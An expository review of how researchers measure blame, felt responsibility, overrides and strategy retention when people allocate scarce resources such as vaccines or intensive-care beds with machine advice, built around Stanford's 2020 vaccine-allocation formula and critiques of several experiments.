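# Measuring moral responsibility when people allocate scarce resources with machine advice

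## What the measures are meant to capture

When hospitals and other services have too few beds, organs or places for the people who need them, a computer may propose who should get one, and a person then accepts or changes the proposal. Researchers who study moral responsibility in such decisions look at whom people blame, how often the person in charge departs from the machine's proposal, and how long that person keeps using a strategy the machine suggested. They also ask whether people find the allocation morally acceptable. All of these came up outside a research setting at Stanford Medical Center in California in December 2020.

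### The Stanford vaccine list

Stanford Health Care's *COVID-19 Vaccine Media Kit* (2020) announced the hospital's first 3,900 doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with another 975 for an affiliated hospital (a total that press reports rounded to 5,000). The workforce numbered roughly 35,000, and an algorithm ranked the staff. The list for the first wave included seven of the more than 1,300 resident physicians, doctors in training who were treating many of the COVID-19 patients. A lottery over the whole workforce would have given them about 180 doses. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020) quotes a letter in which the chief residents complained that the list did include senior faculty who had worked from home since March. When residents protested on Friday 18 December, one of the hospital's directors told them, "Our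 algorithm…clearly didn't work," according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020).

Stanford's algorithm was a points formula, although the word "algorithm" suggests a system that learned from data. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020), each employee received a score between 0 and 3.48, and a higher score meant an earlier dose. Points came from state guidelines, from how common COVID-19 was in the employee's job and department, and from age, with extra for the oldest and youngest staff. Residents rotate between units, so they had no fixed location to enter, and most were at an age that earned no points. Karen Hao, who covered the story for MIT Technology Review, called the algorithm "just a set of rules that were codified into numbers" in Marketplace's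 *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still misclassifies the technique as machine learning, in an entry that also describes a "rules-based formula."

People at Stanford wrote every rule in the formula and could read them all, so the leaders could not excuse themselves by saying they were unable to understand how it worked.

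### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible if they meet two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out. The control condition requires that the person acted freely, with enough power over what they did. The knowledge condition requires that the person was aware of certain things. The usual candidates are what they were doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the existence of an alternative.

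Ignorance does not always excuse a person from blame. In the encyclopedia's example, a man presses a button that he mistakes for a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which a woman is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. He seems blameless if he had no way of knowing what the button did, but if he had ignored a warning sign above it, most philosophers would say that his ignorance is his own fault and that he is still to blame.

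In the Stanford case, control is easier to establish than knowledge. The hospital's own people built the formula and dropped it within days. The dispute was over what the leaders knew. In their apology, the leaders referred to "an outcome we did not anticipate." The day before, the chief residents had written that, as they understood it, the leaders had found the error on Tuesday and decided not to revise the list. The chief medical officer declined to tell The Stanford Daily whether that was true and gave a different account, saying that the lists were drafts for review that went out and were mistaken for final versions.

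Outsiders can't easily tell who was right, but the answer may matter less than it seems. In Ross and Brodwin (2020), *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, the Harvard epidemiologist Andrew Beam describes a test the hospital could have run by email, asking staff to enter their job, age and level of training and then seeing who ranked highest. If such an easy check would have exposed the gap, "we did not know" is a weak defence.

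A machine that has learned from data makes both conditions harder to apply. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, discuss a system that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis (no scarcity is involved). The clinician makes the final choice and meets both conditions for that choice, but has no direct control over how the system arrives at its recommendation and often cannot find out. The clinician then has two unattractive options: to form an independent opinion on every patient, so that the machine adds little, or to accept the advice blindly, which further weakens control and knowledge. Counting how often clinicians depart from the advice is one way to try to infer which option they have taken.

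### Four things the word covers

The question of who was responsible at Stanford had several correct answers because "responsible" has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and separates causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. Someone measuring responsibility in an allocation needs a slightly different list, which can mostly omit legal liability but has to include the decision-maker's own feelings.

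The broadest sense of responsibility is causing an outcome. Porter and colleagues require only that something be *a* cause, meaning a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. By that test, the points for age, the blank location field, the size of the delivery and the decision to publish the list were all causes of the residents' exclusion. A formula can be a cause, but on their account it cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. A person can also cause something without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect.

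Responsibility can mean a duty that comes with a person's role. The chief residents used the word in this sense when they wrote of "a human responsibility of oversight over such algorithms." A duty exists before anything goes wrong, whether or not the person who holds it thinks about it.

Felt responsibility is a state of the decision-maker's mind, and researchers measure it by asking people to rate how responsible they feel. The Stanford leaders wrote that they took "complete responsibility," but a public apology issued after a protest is poor evidence of what anyone felt. Psychologists are interested in the feeling partly because people who share a task feel less responsible for it. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in personnel selection, calls this diffusion of responsibility and notes that it also happens when people share a task with a machine. People can feel less responsible even though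 their duty has not changed, a distinction that *Owning what one did not make* draws for people who do creative work with AI.

Blame is a judgement that someone is at fault, and it can fall on a person who had little control. Porter and colleagues discuss the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to the machine takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. At Stanford, blame first shifted the other way, from the leaders to the algorithm, and the residents objected. One of them wrote to NPR that people had made the algorithm and reviewed its results several times. "The ones who ultimately approved the decisions are responsible," she added.

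The question "how responsible was the doctor?" can be answered in any of these senses. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions (no scarcity), addressed this by distinguishing eight notions, including task, obligation, cause, blame and liability. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) instead combined several notions into one score. Participants read about an AI-assisted legal decision (again no scarcity) and rated a human reviewer on legal responsibility, accountability, blame, the duty to prevent error and responsibility for confirming the recommendation. The five ratings were averaged, although the paper calls them "related but non-equivalent." A drop in such an average could mean that participants blamed the reviewer less or that they thought the reviewer's duty was smaller, and the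 average alone doesn't show which.

### Scarcity, and a ward with four beds

Scarcity here means a fixed supply smaller than the number of people with a claim on it, so that giving to one denies another. Scarcity at Stanford was real but mild, since further shipments were due every week and the residents lost only an early place in the queue. With the same formula and twice the vaccine, there would have been much less to protest about. The chair of pediatrics, Mary Leonard, wrote that the formula placed most residents and fellows within the first 10,000 doses, and that the leaders had failed to see that almost none would fall within the first 5,000.

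Scarcity is easily confused with time pressure and high stakes, which often accompany it. Time pressure is a shortage of time to decide, and high stakes mean that a lot depends on the result.

Suppose twenty patients need intensive care tonight and the hospital has four free beds, so sixteen will go without one whatever the doctor on duty decides. A machine estimates each patient's chance of surviving with a bed and recommends the four with the best chances, labeled patients 1 to 4. The doctor has ten minutes to accept the list or change it.

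Scarcity, time pressure and life-or-death stakes can each be removed from this case separately. If the hospital had twenty beds, there would be no scarcity, but the patients would be just as ill and the doctor would have just as little time. If the doctor had until tomorrow afternoon and the patients would stay stable until then, there would be no time pressure, but beds would be just as short. If the doctor were allocating four single rooms among patients who were recovering well, instead of intensive-care beds, there would still be scarcity, but nobody's life would depend on the decision.

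Real emergencies rarely let researchers separate scarcity from time pressure. As *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference* points out, the vaccine rollout combined a limited supply with a need to distribute it as fast as possible. A researcher who compares a frantic ward that is short of beds with a calm ward that has plenty is varying at least scarcity and time pressure, and cannot tell which of them affected the blame. Experiments can run into the same problem, whether they create scarcity with real goods or ask participants to imagine it.

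Scarcity also changes what happens when someone disagrees with the machine. A doctor who rejects a recommended drug dose affects one patient, but the doctor on this ward can give patient 9 a bed only by taking it from someone else, say patient 4. Any final decision that departs from the recommendation is an override, and an override that replaces one person with another under a fixed supply is a swap. Stanford had swaps too. ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford's First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports that the chair of surgery asked colleagues on the list to bring a resident who saw patients and let that person have the dose. A study has to state whether it counts the doctor's swap as one override in one list or one in four beds, because its override rate can't be interpreted otherwise.

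Moral endorsement is the judgement that an allocation, or the procedure behind it, is morally acceptable or desirable. Someone may endorse one without the other. They may think it right to rank patients by their chance of survival, for example, and still be appalled by a particular list that this ranking produces. The Stanford residents objected both to the result and to having had no say in it.

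Strategy retention is the continued use of a decision rule that the machine suggested. If a machine suggests ranking patients by their chance of survival, and a doctor keeps doing so after the machine breaks down, she has retained its strategy. Stanford dropped its machine's strategy and let each department name the staff at highest risk.

### Who does the judging and who does the deciding

Blame usually comes from observers, who judge someone else's decision, while overrides and retention come from decision-makers. On the invented ward, suppose the doctor gives patient 4's bed to patient 9, and patient 4 dies. An observer typically reads about this in a vignette, a short written case that already includes the death. The doctor chose before anyone had died, with twenty charts in front of her, and she may have known something about patient 9 that the vignette leaves out. The observer can take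 time to think it over and will never have to face either family.

Observers also differ among themselves. The residents who blamed Stanford's leaders had lost something by the decision, unlike people who read about it in a questionnaire, who may not even be judging the same event. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) turned the Stanford case into a vignette (imagined scarcity). The hospital's points formula became an "artificial intelligence," which in one version had a name, a dog and a favourite film. Participants rated the fault of the AI, its programmers, the company and the government, but not that of the leaders who had approved the list, with whom the residents were angry. Ratings like these show how readers divide fault among the listed parties, but not how much they would have assigned to the decision-maker.

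An override records what a doctor did but not why. She may have felt responsible for patient 9, known a fact that the machine lacked, or simply distrusted computers. So if a shortage of beds made observers blame doctors more but did not make doctors override more often, the two findings would not conflict. The observers would have judged blame knowing the outcome, while the doctors would have decided what to do before knowing it. To connect the two measures, a researcher could record doctors' decisions, ask those doctors how responsible they feel, and then show the same decisions to observers. No study so far appears to have measured blame, overrides and retention together while varying scarcity, so the evidence on each comes largely from separate groups of people.

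## Creating scarcity in an experiment

To find out how scarcity affects blame or overrides, a researcher has to create a shortage and compare it with another condition. On the invented ward, with twenty patients and four free beds, the researcher could give some participants four beds and others twenty. But the two groups' tasks would also differ in ways other than scarcity, and much of the design work goes into limiting those differences.

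### Patients, beds and consequences

The simplest design is a forced choice between two patients for one bed. Gradwohl, Neth and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit discrimination and ingroup favoritism, but no implicit biases*, gave each of 2,296 people 19 hypothetical triage scenarios, so the scarcity was imagined. Forced choices are quick, and everyone judges the same cases, but they leave out patients who have not arrived yet. A doctor with one bed left at nine in the evening is partly choosing between the man in front of her and somebody who may come in at midnight. Participants face that choice only if patients arrive in a stream, but then each decision alters the next. If one participant has filled the last bed and another has kept it open, they judge patient 6 in different circumstances, even though they read the same chart.

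The researcher also decides how the supply runs down. If participants start with a fixed number of beds and use them up, scarcity depends partly on their own behaviour, because careless participants create a worse shortage for themselves. The researcher can instead schedule a cut, such as closing two beds after the eighth patient, so that everyone faces it at the same point. But the cut may surprise participants, and the surprise, rather than the scarcity, could then explain a change in their decisions.

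Consequences can be hypothetical or paid. Liang and Li (2026), in *When resources run short*, used small amounts of real money. Seventy Chinese students watched fictional players, whom they believed to be real, divide 100 tokens unfairly, and could spend their own tokens to punish the unfair player. The students' basic fee was 3 yuan (30 tokens) in the scarcity condition and 15 yuan (150 tokens) in the other. They spent an average of 7.00 tokens on punishment under scarcity and 8.59 in the other condition. But every student went through both conditions, so they could see what had changed and guess what the researchers expected. When Liang and Li looked only at the condition each student met first, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

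The shortage in that experiment was real, but it affected the participants' own money. When a doctor has too few beds to allocate, her patients go without, while she loses nothing herself. A closer paid equivalent would give participants a few real vouchers to distribute among a larger number of real people, so that each refusal left someone without a voucher.

### What to compare the shortage with

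*The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (2025) reports one of the few experiments that include a group with abundant supply. Participants played doctors deciding which patients should get a fictitious treatment, and the imagined supply of doses was either scarce or plentiful.

Abundance can itself influence decisions. In *Impact of nonclinical factors on intensive care unit admission decisions* (2021), physicians read about patients and imagined that beds were either scarce or available. The shortage made no difference for patients who clearly belonged in intensive care. For patients whom experts would have refused, the odds of admission were 2.47 times as high when beds were available. If a machine had recommended refusing those patients, the physicians would have overridden it more often when beds were plentiful, so overrides don't necessarily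 rise with scarcity.

A second comparison, with participants who get no advice, shows what people would have decided alone. Combining the two comparisons gives four conditions, with scarce or ample beds and with or without a recommendation. In an invented example, 60% of participants give patient 4 a bed under scarcity without advice, and 80% do when the machine recommends it. With ample beds, the figures are 95% and 98%. The larger increase under scarcity, 20 points against 3, may not mean that advice matters more there, because with ample beds nearly everyone gave patient 4 a bed without advice, which left little room for an increase. The researcher therefore needs some patients about whom people disagree even when beds are plentiful.

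### Checking that participants noticed

Participants may skim past the number of beds, so researchers ask them about it afterwards. Students in Liang and Li's experiment rated the adequacy of their resources at 3.47 out of 7 under scarcity and 5.21 without it, which suggests that the manipulation worked. However, the scale was oddly labeled, with "very severe" as the top score for adequacy.

Participants can also notice a shortage without being troubled by it. Szecsi, Bognar and Szaszi (2025), in *Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance of the poor*, showed Hungarian participants either reminders of financial scarcity, such as "unpaid bills", or neutral phrases. The task itself involved no shortage. The financial phrases made people think about scarcity but did not make them worry about money, so a check that measured only thoughts would have missed the lack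 of worry. For the ward, three short questions would cover most of this: how many beds were free, whether there were enough for everyone who needed one, and how much the shortage weighed on the participant. A separate question should cover whether there was enough time.

### Keeping time pressure out

The safest way to vary scarcity is to change only the number of beds. Adding patients also creates a shortage, but it gives participants more charts to read. Removing beds can still create time pressure. Ten minutes is plenty when there are twenty beds for twenty patients, because nobody needs to compare patients, but it may feel short when there are only four beds. The researcher can remove the time limit, as Liang and Li did, and record how long people take.

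Another option is to vary scarcity and mental load separately. Ramos and Forte (2016), in *Impact of bed availability and cognitive load*, described a trial in which physicians read about patients in imagined situations where either only one bed was left or beds were not scarce. In both situations, some physicians answered under a heavier mental load. This design can separate the effects of scarcity and load, but not those of time pressure and noise, because the load combined distracting videos, sounds and a time limit.

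Time pressure can lower people's sense of responsibility even when nothing is scarce. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 Belgian military cadets and officers to play drone operators and decide whether to attack. Participants had either 15 seconds or 4 to decide, with or without an AI system's recommendation, and then rated their responsibility from −100 to 100. The average rating fell from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4, and from 75.2 without the AI to 69.1 with it. Both drops are small but statistically significant. A researcher who put a time limit only on the scarce-bed group could therefore mistake an effect of time pressure for an effect of scarcity.

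Salatino and colleagues expected hurried participants to rely more on the AI. But they analysed how often participants attacked, not how often they followed the advice, so the results don't show whether they did rely on it more. Participants also saw a good or bad outcome before they rated their responsibility, so their ratings are partly a reaction to that outcome.

Scarcity can also change how often a choice comes up. In *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026) found this problem in a well-known 2012 experiment. Participants shot blueberries at targets on a screen, so the scarcity was real, but only of shots in a game. "Poor" players had 3 shots per level and "rich" players had 15. Among players who could not borrow extra shots, the poor scored 2.31 points per shot and the rich 1.67. The original researchers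 concluded that scarcity had made the poor concentrate harder.

The simpler explanation is that poor players never took the low-scoring late shots. Targets disappeared once hit, so the first shot on a level earned an average of 2.81 points, the third 1.80 and the fifteenth 0.69. A large 2019 replication found no meaningful difference between the groups on the first three shots, which both could take. Where borrowing was allowed, poor players borrowed more, but they had the chance to borrow on 45% of levels, compared with 2% for rich players. When they had the chance, poor players borrowed 69% of the time and rich players borrowed every time.

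Counts of overrides can mislead in the same way. With a bed for every patient, a doctor has no reason to swap anyone, so swaps will rise under scarcity even if her view of the machine stays the same. Pesch and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by running a new game in which both groups got the same ten insurance offers. Poor and rich players bought about the same number of the eight worthwhile policies (4.74 and 4.92). On the ward, the researcher could present the same few patients early in both conditions, while a bed is still free, and compare overrides for those patients alone.

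### A simulated pandemic ward

*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the invented ward, a Dutch computer simulation of triage in a pandemic. The scarcity was imagined, but the researchers ran the experiment in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared they would soon have to ration intensive care. Twenty-one educated adults with no medical background played the physician and were paid 15 euros an hour.

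Each participant worked through four rounds of 16 fictional patients. Each round had three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, so at least seven patients had to go home, where treatment was unlimited. Participants did not know how many patients would come. They chose the order in which to see patients, who could get worse or die while waiting. Participants received written guidelines for setting priorities, simplified from the official Dutch ones.

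Participants did the first round without the machine. The other three rounds came in random order. In one, the machine gave information and advice and the participant decided. In another, the participant assigned some patients to the machine and kept the rest. In the third, the machine decided about every patient, following instructions based on the participant's own stated values.

The machine was a hand-written scoring formula, so the results are more informative about dividing up work than about what present-day AI can do. It gave 1 to 3 points for the severity of symptoms, then added or subtracted up to one point for fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession. A score of 3 meant intensive care and a score of 2 meant the ward. In the paper's example, a participant favours older people, women, married people and care workers. A single male librarian of 28 with moderate symptoms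 and low fitness would score 1.2 and go home, while a married nurse of 62 with the same symptoms and fitness would score 2.6 and get a ward bed.

| Who decided | Moral load | Felt control | Compliance with guidelines | Match with own values (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Higher | No reliable difference | Lowest | −0.02 |
| Participant, with advice | Higher | No reliable difference | Second highest | 0.12 |
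| Participant and machine, sharing patients | Higher | No reliable difference | Highest | −0.22 |
| Machine, following instructions | Lowest | No reliable difference | Not reliably different from participant alone | −0.14 |

Moral load was the average of four ratings. One was for the statement "I felt responsible for the well-being of the patients," which directly measures felt responsibility. The other three concerned unclear guidelines, reluctance and discomfort. The average was lower when the machine decided, which could therefore mean that people felt less responsible, or only that they felt less uncomfortable.

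The felt-control questions have a different weakness. They covered keeping an overview, time pressure and whether the decisions were good, but not whether the participant could steer the machine. As Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge, someone could be pleased with how the beds were shared out without having influenced it.

Only 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines. Some violations were unavoidable because more patients had severe symptoms than there were intensive-care beds. Van den Bosch and colleagues think participants also broke the guidelines on purpose. A participant might put a severely ill but fit patient on the ward, expecting that patient to survive there, and save the intensive-care bed for someone worse off.

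Under the guideline score, this could not count as good judgement. An ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience had marked which placements complied for each of the 64 patients separately, without seeing how many beds were free. Suppose one intensive-care bed is left, and the nurse has marked intensive care as the only acceptable placement for both patient A, who is fit, and patient B, who arrives later and is frail. A participant gets one violation whether they give the bed to A or save it for B, even if A would have survived on the ward and B would not. If B never arrives, only a participant who saved the bed gets a violation.

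Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that saving beds raised compliance across the whole group of patients. It is hard to see how it could under this scoring, and they concede that their design can't establish whether participants used the strategy. Scores would be fairer if experts judged each decision knowing the bed count, but this would take more work. The same problem affects overrides. The machine's formula used a free intensive-care bed whenever a patient scored 3 or more, so a participant who held one back would be overriding the machine to plan ahead rather than because they distrusted it.

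The near-zero match between decisions and personal values probably comes from how the study measured it, rather than from people ignoring their principles. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame their blunt questions about those principles, such as whether married parents should have priority. The scoring is at least as likely a cause. The match was no better when the machine decided, even though its formula included the participant's values. Marital status could move a patient's score by only 0.2 points in either direction, while each step in severity moved it by a full point. A participant who favoured married people but sent home a married patient with mild symptoms got a −1 for acting against that value, even though the symptoms were the obvious reason.

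The study has no condition with ample beds, so its results can't be attributed to scarcity. Patients also arrived rapidly, so any effect of the shortage can't be separated from that of time pressure. Because the round without advice always came first, later improvements may be partly due to practice. The sample of 21 lay people is also a small one from which to predict what doctors would do. By contrast, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021) used an earlier version of this task with domain experts, and *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (2023) had 32 Vienna physicians do an imagined triage with AI advice.

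### How large an effect to expect

A shortage might change what people consider right, as well as what they do. Strand, Gustavsson and Tinghög (2025) tested this using imagined scarcity in *Do Moral Views Change during a Crisis?*, a study of 1,404 people in Britain. Half read that a natural catastrophe had left the health system unable to treat everyone in need, while the others read no scenario. All then used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate three principles from Swedish law for setting priorities in health care.

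Strand and colleagues expected the crisis to raise support for cost-effectiveness and lower support for the two principles concerned with equality, which were equal human dignity and priority to need. Instead, support for cost-effectiveness and dignity fell slightly, while support for need rose. The ranking did not change, with dignity averaging 6.20, need 5.58 and cost-effectiveness 4.84. The crisis explained 0.3% to 0.6% of the variation in ratings of each principle. Wording had a much larger effect on ratings of two of the three. Distributing resources "according to needs" was more popular than giving more to people with the most severe illnesses and worst quality of life, and this difference in wording explained about 4% of the variation.

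These results are weak evidence that scarcity does not change moral views. The manipulation was two sentences long, and the comparison group was also asked about "priority setting," which makes little sense unless resources are limited. So both groups probably had some scarcity in mind. Participants also rated principles without having to turn anyone away. A real crisis may have a stronger effect. *Solidarity and Fairness in Times of Crisis* (2020) reports an experiment with more than 8,000 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Those who first answered questions about the pandemic became more willing to put society's problems ahead of their own.

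Small effects are common in the wider psychology of scarcity, most of which concerns people who are short of money themselves. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 scarcity studies online, some involving imagined scarcity and others real scarcity, with samples 2.5 times the original size. Only four produced significant results, and 80% of the effects were smaller than in the original studies. In three of those four, people made financial or consumer decisions under a financial constraint. One of the failed replications is relevant to allocation. Reminding people of scarcity had no overall effect on how selfishly or generously they behaved, according to FORRT's *On the Psychology of Scarcity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

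*Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review* (2022) withdrew one of the audit's replications because its materials differed from the original's, leaving four successes out of 19. It also corrected two analyses, with little change in the results, and noted that two of the 20 findings had not been significant originally. Researchers behind some of the original studies, who had pointed out the errors in the analyses, published a rebuttal, *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023).

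Later work still does not support the general claim that thinking about scarcity impairs the mind. Szecsi and colleagues tested 4,280 participants and found strong evidence that the financial phrases they used did not affect the attention of poorer and richer people differently. *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making* (2026) reports that thinking about urgent financial needs lowered scores on a reasoning test from 61.5% to 54.6% in one Chinese region, Yunnan, but had no effect in another, Shaanxi.

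Someone planning a study of scarcity and machine advice would need about 1,300 people to detect a difference as large as the largest crisis effect in Strand and colleagues' experiment, assuming two equal groups and the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting one as small as the smallest would take about 2,600. Van den Bosch and colleagues tested their participants three at a time in a quiet room and could not have reached these numbers. A simulation like theirs needs to make people feel the shortage more strongly than two sentences of text would, and to collect many decisions from each participant, both when beds are scarce and when they are ample, in random order.

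## Asking people whom they blame

Suppose patient 9 on the invented ward gets no bed and dies, and observers read about the case. A researcher who wants to know whom they blame has to choose how to word the question and how to format the answers, and either choice can change the result.

### Ratings, shares and punishment

Blame questions come in three main formats. Observers can rate each party separately, for example from 0 (no blame) to 100 (the most possible). They can divide a fixed total of 100% among the parties or, equivalently when there are two parties, move a single slider between them. Or they can receive money and decide how much of it to give up to take money away from the person they blame.

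A researcher can convert separate blame ratings into shares. Suppose observers rate the physician's blame at 70, the machine's at 40 and the hospital's at 60. The ratings add up to 170, so the physician's share is 70/170, or 41%, while the machine's is 24% and the hospital's is 35%. A second group, told that the machine had a known fault, rates it 80 and gives the physician and the hospital the same ratings as the first group did. The total is now 210, so the physician's share falls to 33% even though the physician's rating hasn't changed. A researcher who had collected only shares might conclude that a faulty machine reduces the blame on physicians.

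Shares can't be converted back into ratings. Ratings of 7, 4 and 6 give the same shares as 70, 40 and 60, so shares can't be used to tell whether observers assigned a lot of blame or very little. This is a serious problem in a study of scarcity, because observers might think that nobody deserves much blame when sixteen patients have to go without a bed. All three ratings might then halve while the shares stayed the same.

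Fixed totals suit some purposes, such as asking how the doctor, the manufacturer and the hospital should split the compensation. They also make observers weigh the parties against each other, whereas on separate scales some people give everyone a high score. But leaving a party off the list is a bigger problem with a fixed total. If the government is missing, an observer who mainly blames it for closing beds has to assign all the blame to parties they consider less at fault.

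### What the question asks about

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes the steps by which people come to blame someone. People first notice that an event has violated a norm, then decide whether somebody caused it and, if so, whether that person acted intentionally. Blame for an intentional act depends on the person's reasons, and a good reason reduces it. Blame for an unintentional act depends on whether the person had a duty to prevent the event (obligation) and whether they could have foreseen and prevented it (capacity). People skip steps when they already know the answer.

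On the ward, the doctor intentionally refuses patient 9 a bed, so observers should consider her reasons, and saving the four patients with the best chances is a fairly strong one. She does not intend the death, so observers who focus on it should ask whether she could have prevented it. She could have given patient 9 a bed, but she could not have given everyone one. The theory therefore predicts that scarcity reduces blame, either by justifying the refusal or by limiting what the doctor could have done. It also explains why people may blame patients for illnesses they could have avoided, which affects views about who deserves a bed.

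*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) tested the parts of the theory about obligation and capacity in a setting with AI advice but no scarcity. Across two experiments, 911 participants classified pictures of mushrooms as edible or poisonous with help from an AI app. They then read a story in which the app's mistake led to a poisoning. In the second experiment, how much participants blamed each party depended on how far they thought it had the duty and the ability to prevent the poisoning.

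Blaming someone differs from judging that something was wrong. Malle (2021) argues in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, that judgements of wrongness usually concern intentional actions, whereas blame is directed at a person and can be for an accident. An observer might think it was right to follow the machine's list but still blame the doctor for missing an obvious error in patient 9's chart. Outcomes also affect blame more than they affect judgements of wrongness. Kupfer (2026) likewise concludes in *Mental states* that the weight people give to what a person had in mind and to what happened differs between judgements of wrongness, blame and punishment.

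"Responsible" is a riskier word to use in a questionnaire because it has several meanings. According to Malle, moral psychologists have almost entirely stopped measuring responsibility for this reason. Researchers who study AI still often measure it.

| Judgement | Question for the ward | What the answer should depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Did the doctor's decision lead to patient 9's death? | Whether patient 9 would have lived if she had decided differently |
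| Wrongness | Was it morally wrong to refuse patient 9 a bed? | The decision and her reasons for it |
| Blame | How much blame does the doctor deserve for the death? | Her reasons, her duties, and what she could have foreseen and prevented |
| Responsibility | How responsible was the doctor? | Any of the above, or simply her job |
| Punishment | How much of her bonus should the doctor lose? | Blame, plus views about whether punishing her is useful or fair |

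Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary people distinguish these judgements. Malle describes an experiment on the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of several. Of the participants asked whether diverting it was permissible, 65% said yes. Of those asked instead whether it was morally wrong, 49% said yes, compared with the roughly 35% expected if "wrong" simply meant "not permissible". However, other studies found nearly identical ratings for whether an act was wrong, forbidden or blameworthy. Malle suspects that the design of these studies hid the differences, partly because they used rating scales even for judgements that people normally treat as yes or no.

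People also reinterpret questions that don't fit the case. If asked how permissible an accident was, they may answer as if the question were about blame. Researchers can catch some of this by asking participants to explain their ratings. Asking for explanations also restores a demand for justification that questionnaires leave out. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* points out that communities normally expect people to support blame with evidence, but nobody challenges an anonymous rating.

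### The company that lost blame in one format

Joo's 2024 experiments turned the Stanford case into a vignette and measured blame using both separate ratings and a fixed total. Among the blame experiments in this section, only Joo's vaccine vignettes involve scarcity, and that scarcity is imagined. Joo collected the data in early 2022, so participants probably had little experience with present-day chatbots.

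In the first study, 180 people each read three stories from a set of five. Only the vaccine story involved scarcity. Another, for example, was about software that labeled Black people as gorillas. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility, on average giving the AI 8%, the programmer 40%, the company 35% and the government 17%. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one. Joo calls this kind of shift moral scapegoating.

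The second and third studies varied how human the AI seemed. In the second, participants read the vaccine story and one about censored news, and rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. Making the AI seem human raised its average rating from 2.36 to 3.03. The company's rating, if anything, also rose, from 5.63 to 6.04. The third study involved no scarcity. Participants read that an AI had shown violent videos to a three-year-old, and they again divided 100% of the blame. When the AI seemed human, it got 10.2% instead of 5.8%, and the company got 23.2% instead of 29.5%.

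The company lost blame when participants divided a fixed total but not when they rated each party separately, which looks like the worked example with the physician. But converting the second study's average ratings into shares gives the company about 30% whether or not the AI seems human, so the conversion alone doesn't produce a six-point drop. Participants in the third study may have answered differently because they had to divide a total, as Joo suggests, but they also read a different story with an additional party, the team that managed the AI.

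The drop is also less certain than it looks. Joo tested only for a fall in the company's share and got a p-value of 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A test for a change in either direction would give about 0.09. The rise in the company's rating in the second study had a p-value of 0.08. By the usual standard neither change is significant, and the evidence for the fall is about as strong as the evidence for the rise. The first study has stronger evidence that the company's share falls, but that evidence is only correlational. Researchers could settle the matter with a simple experiment that gives everyone the same story and assigns the two formats at random.

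### One slider for two teammates

Joo's participants gave the AI little of the blame in every study. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, April 2026) found something similar for teams in four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or another human. Participants were not told which member had made the mistake. The bank had no fixed number of loans to give out, so the experiments did not involve scarcity.

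Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two teammates. They gave a human paired with an AI about 10 points more out of 100 than a human paired with another human, with differences ranging from 7 to about 14 points. This held both when participants imagined being the human on the team and when they judged somebody else. In the fourth experiment, observers gave the human 64.1 points with an AI partner and 55.1 with a human one. People who imagined themselves in the job gave themselves 55.6 and 45.3 points, respectively.

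Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that people shift responsibility onto humans who work with AI. The slider can't establish this, because it records only how the two teammates compare, and the same result could arise if people simply held the AI less responsible. Suppose people would rate each of two human colleagues 60 if asked about them separately. The slider would then sit at 50. If they still rated the employee 60 but rated an AI partner only 40, the slider would move to 60. The employee would appear to have gained 10 points of responsibility, about what the experiments found, although nobody held the employee more responsible than before. Separate ratings of the two teammates would have distinguished these explanations.

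The experiments offer some evidence about why people treat an AI partner differently. In the second experiment, participants also used sliders to judge which teammate had more autonomy, and they gave the human more when the partner was an AI. Statistically, this accounted for 5.3 points of a 12.2-point difference in responsibility. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted their autonomy ratings to fit. In the fourth experiment, seeing less of a mind in the AI did not account for the difference in responsibility.

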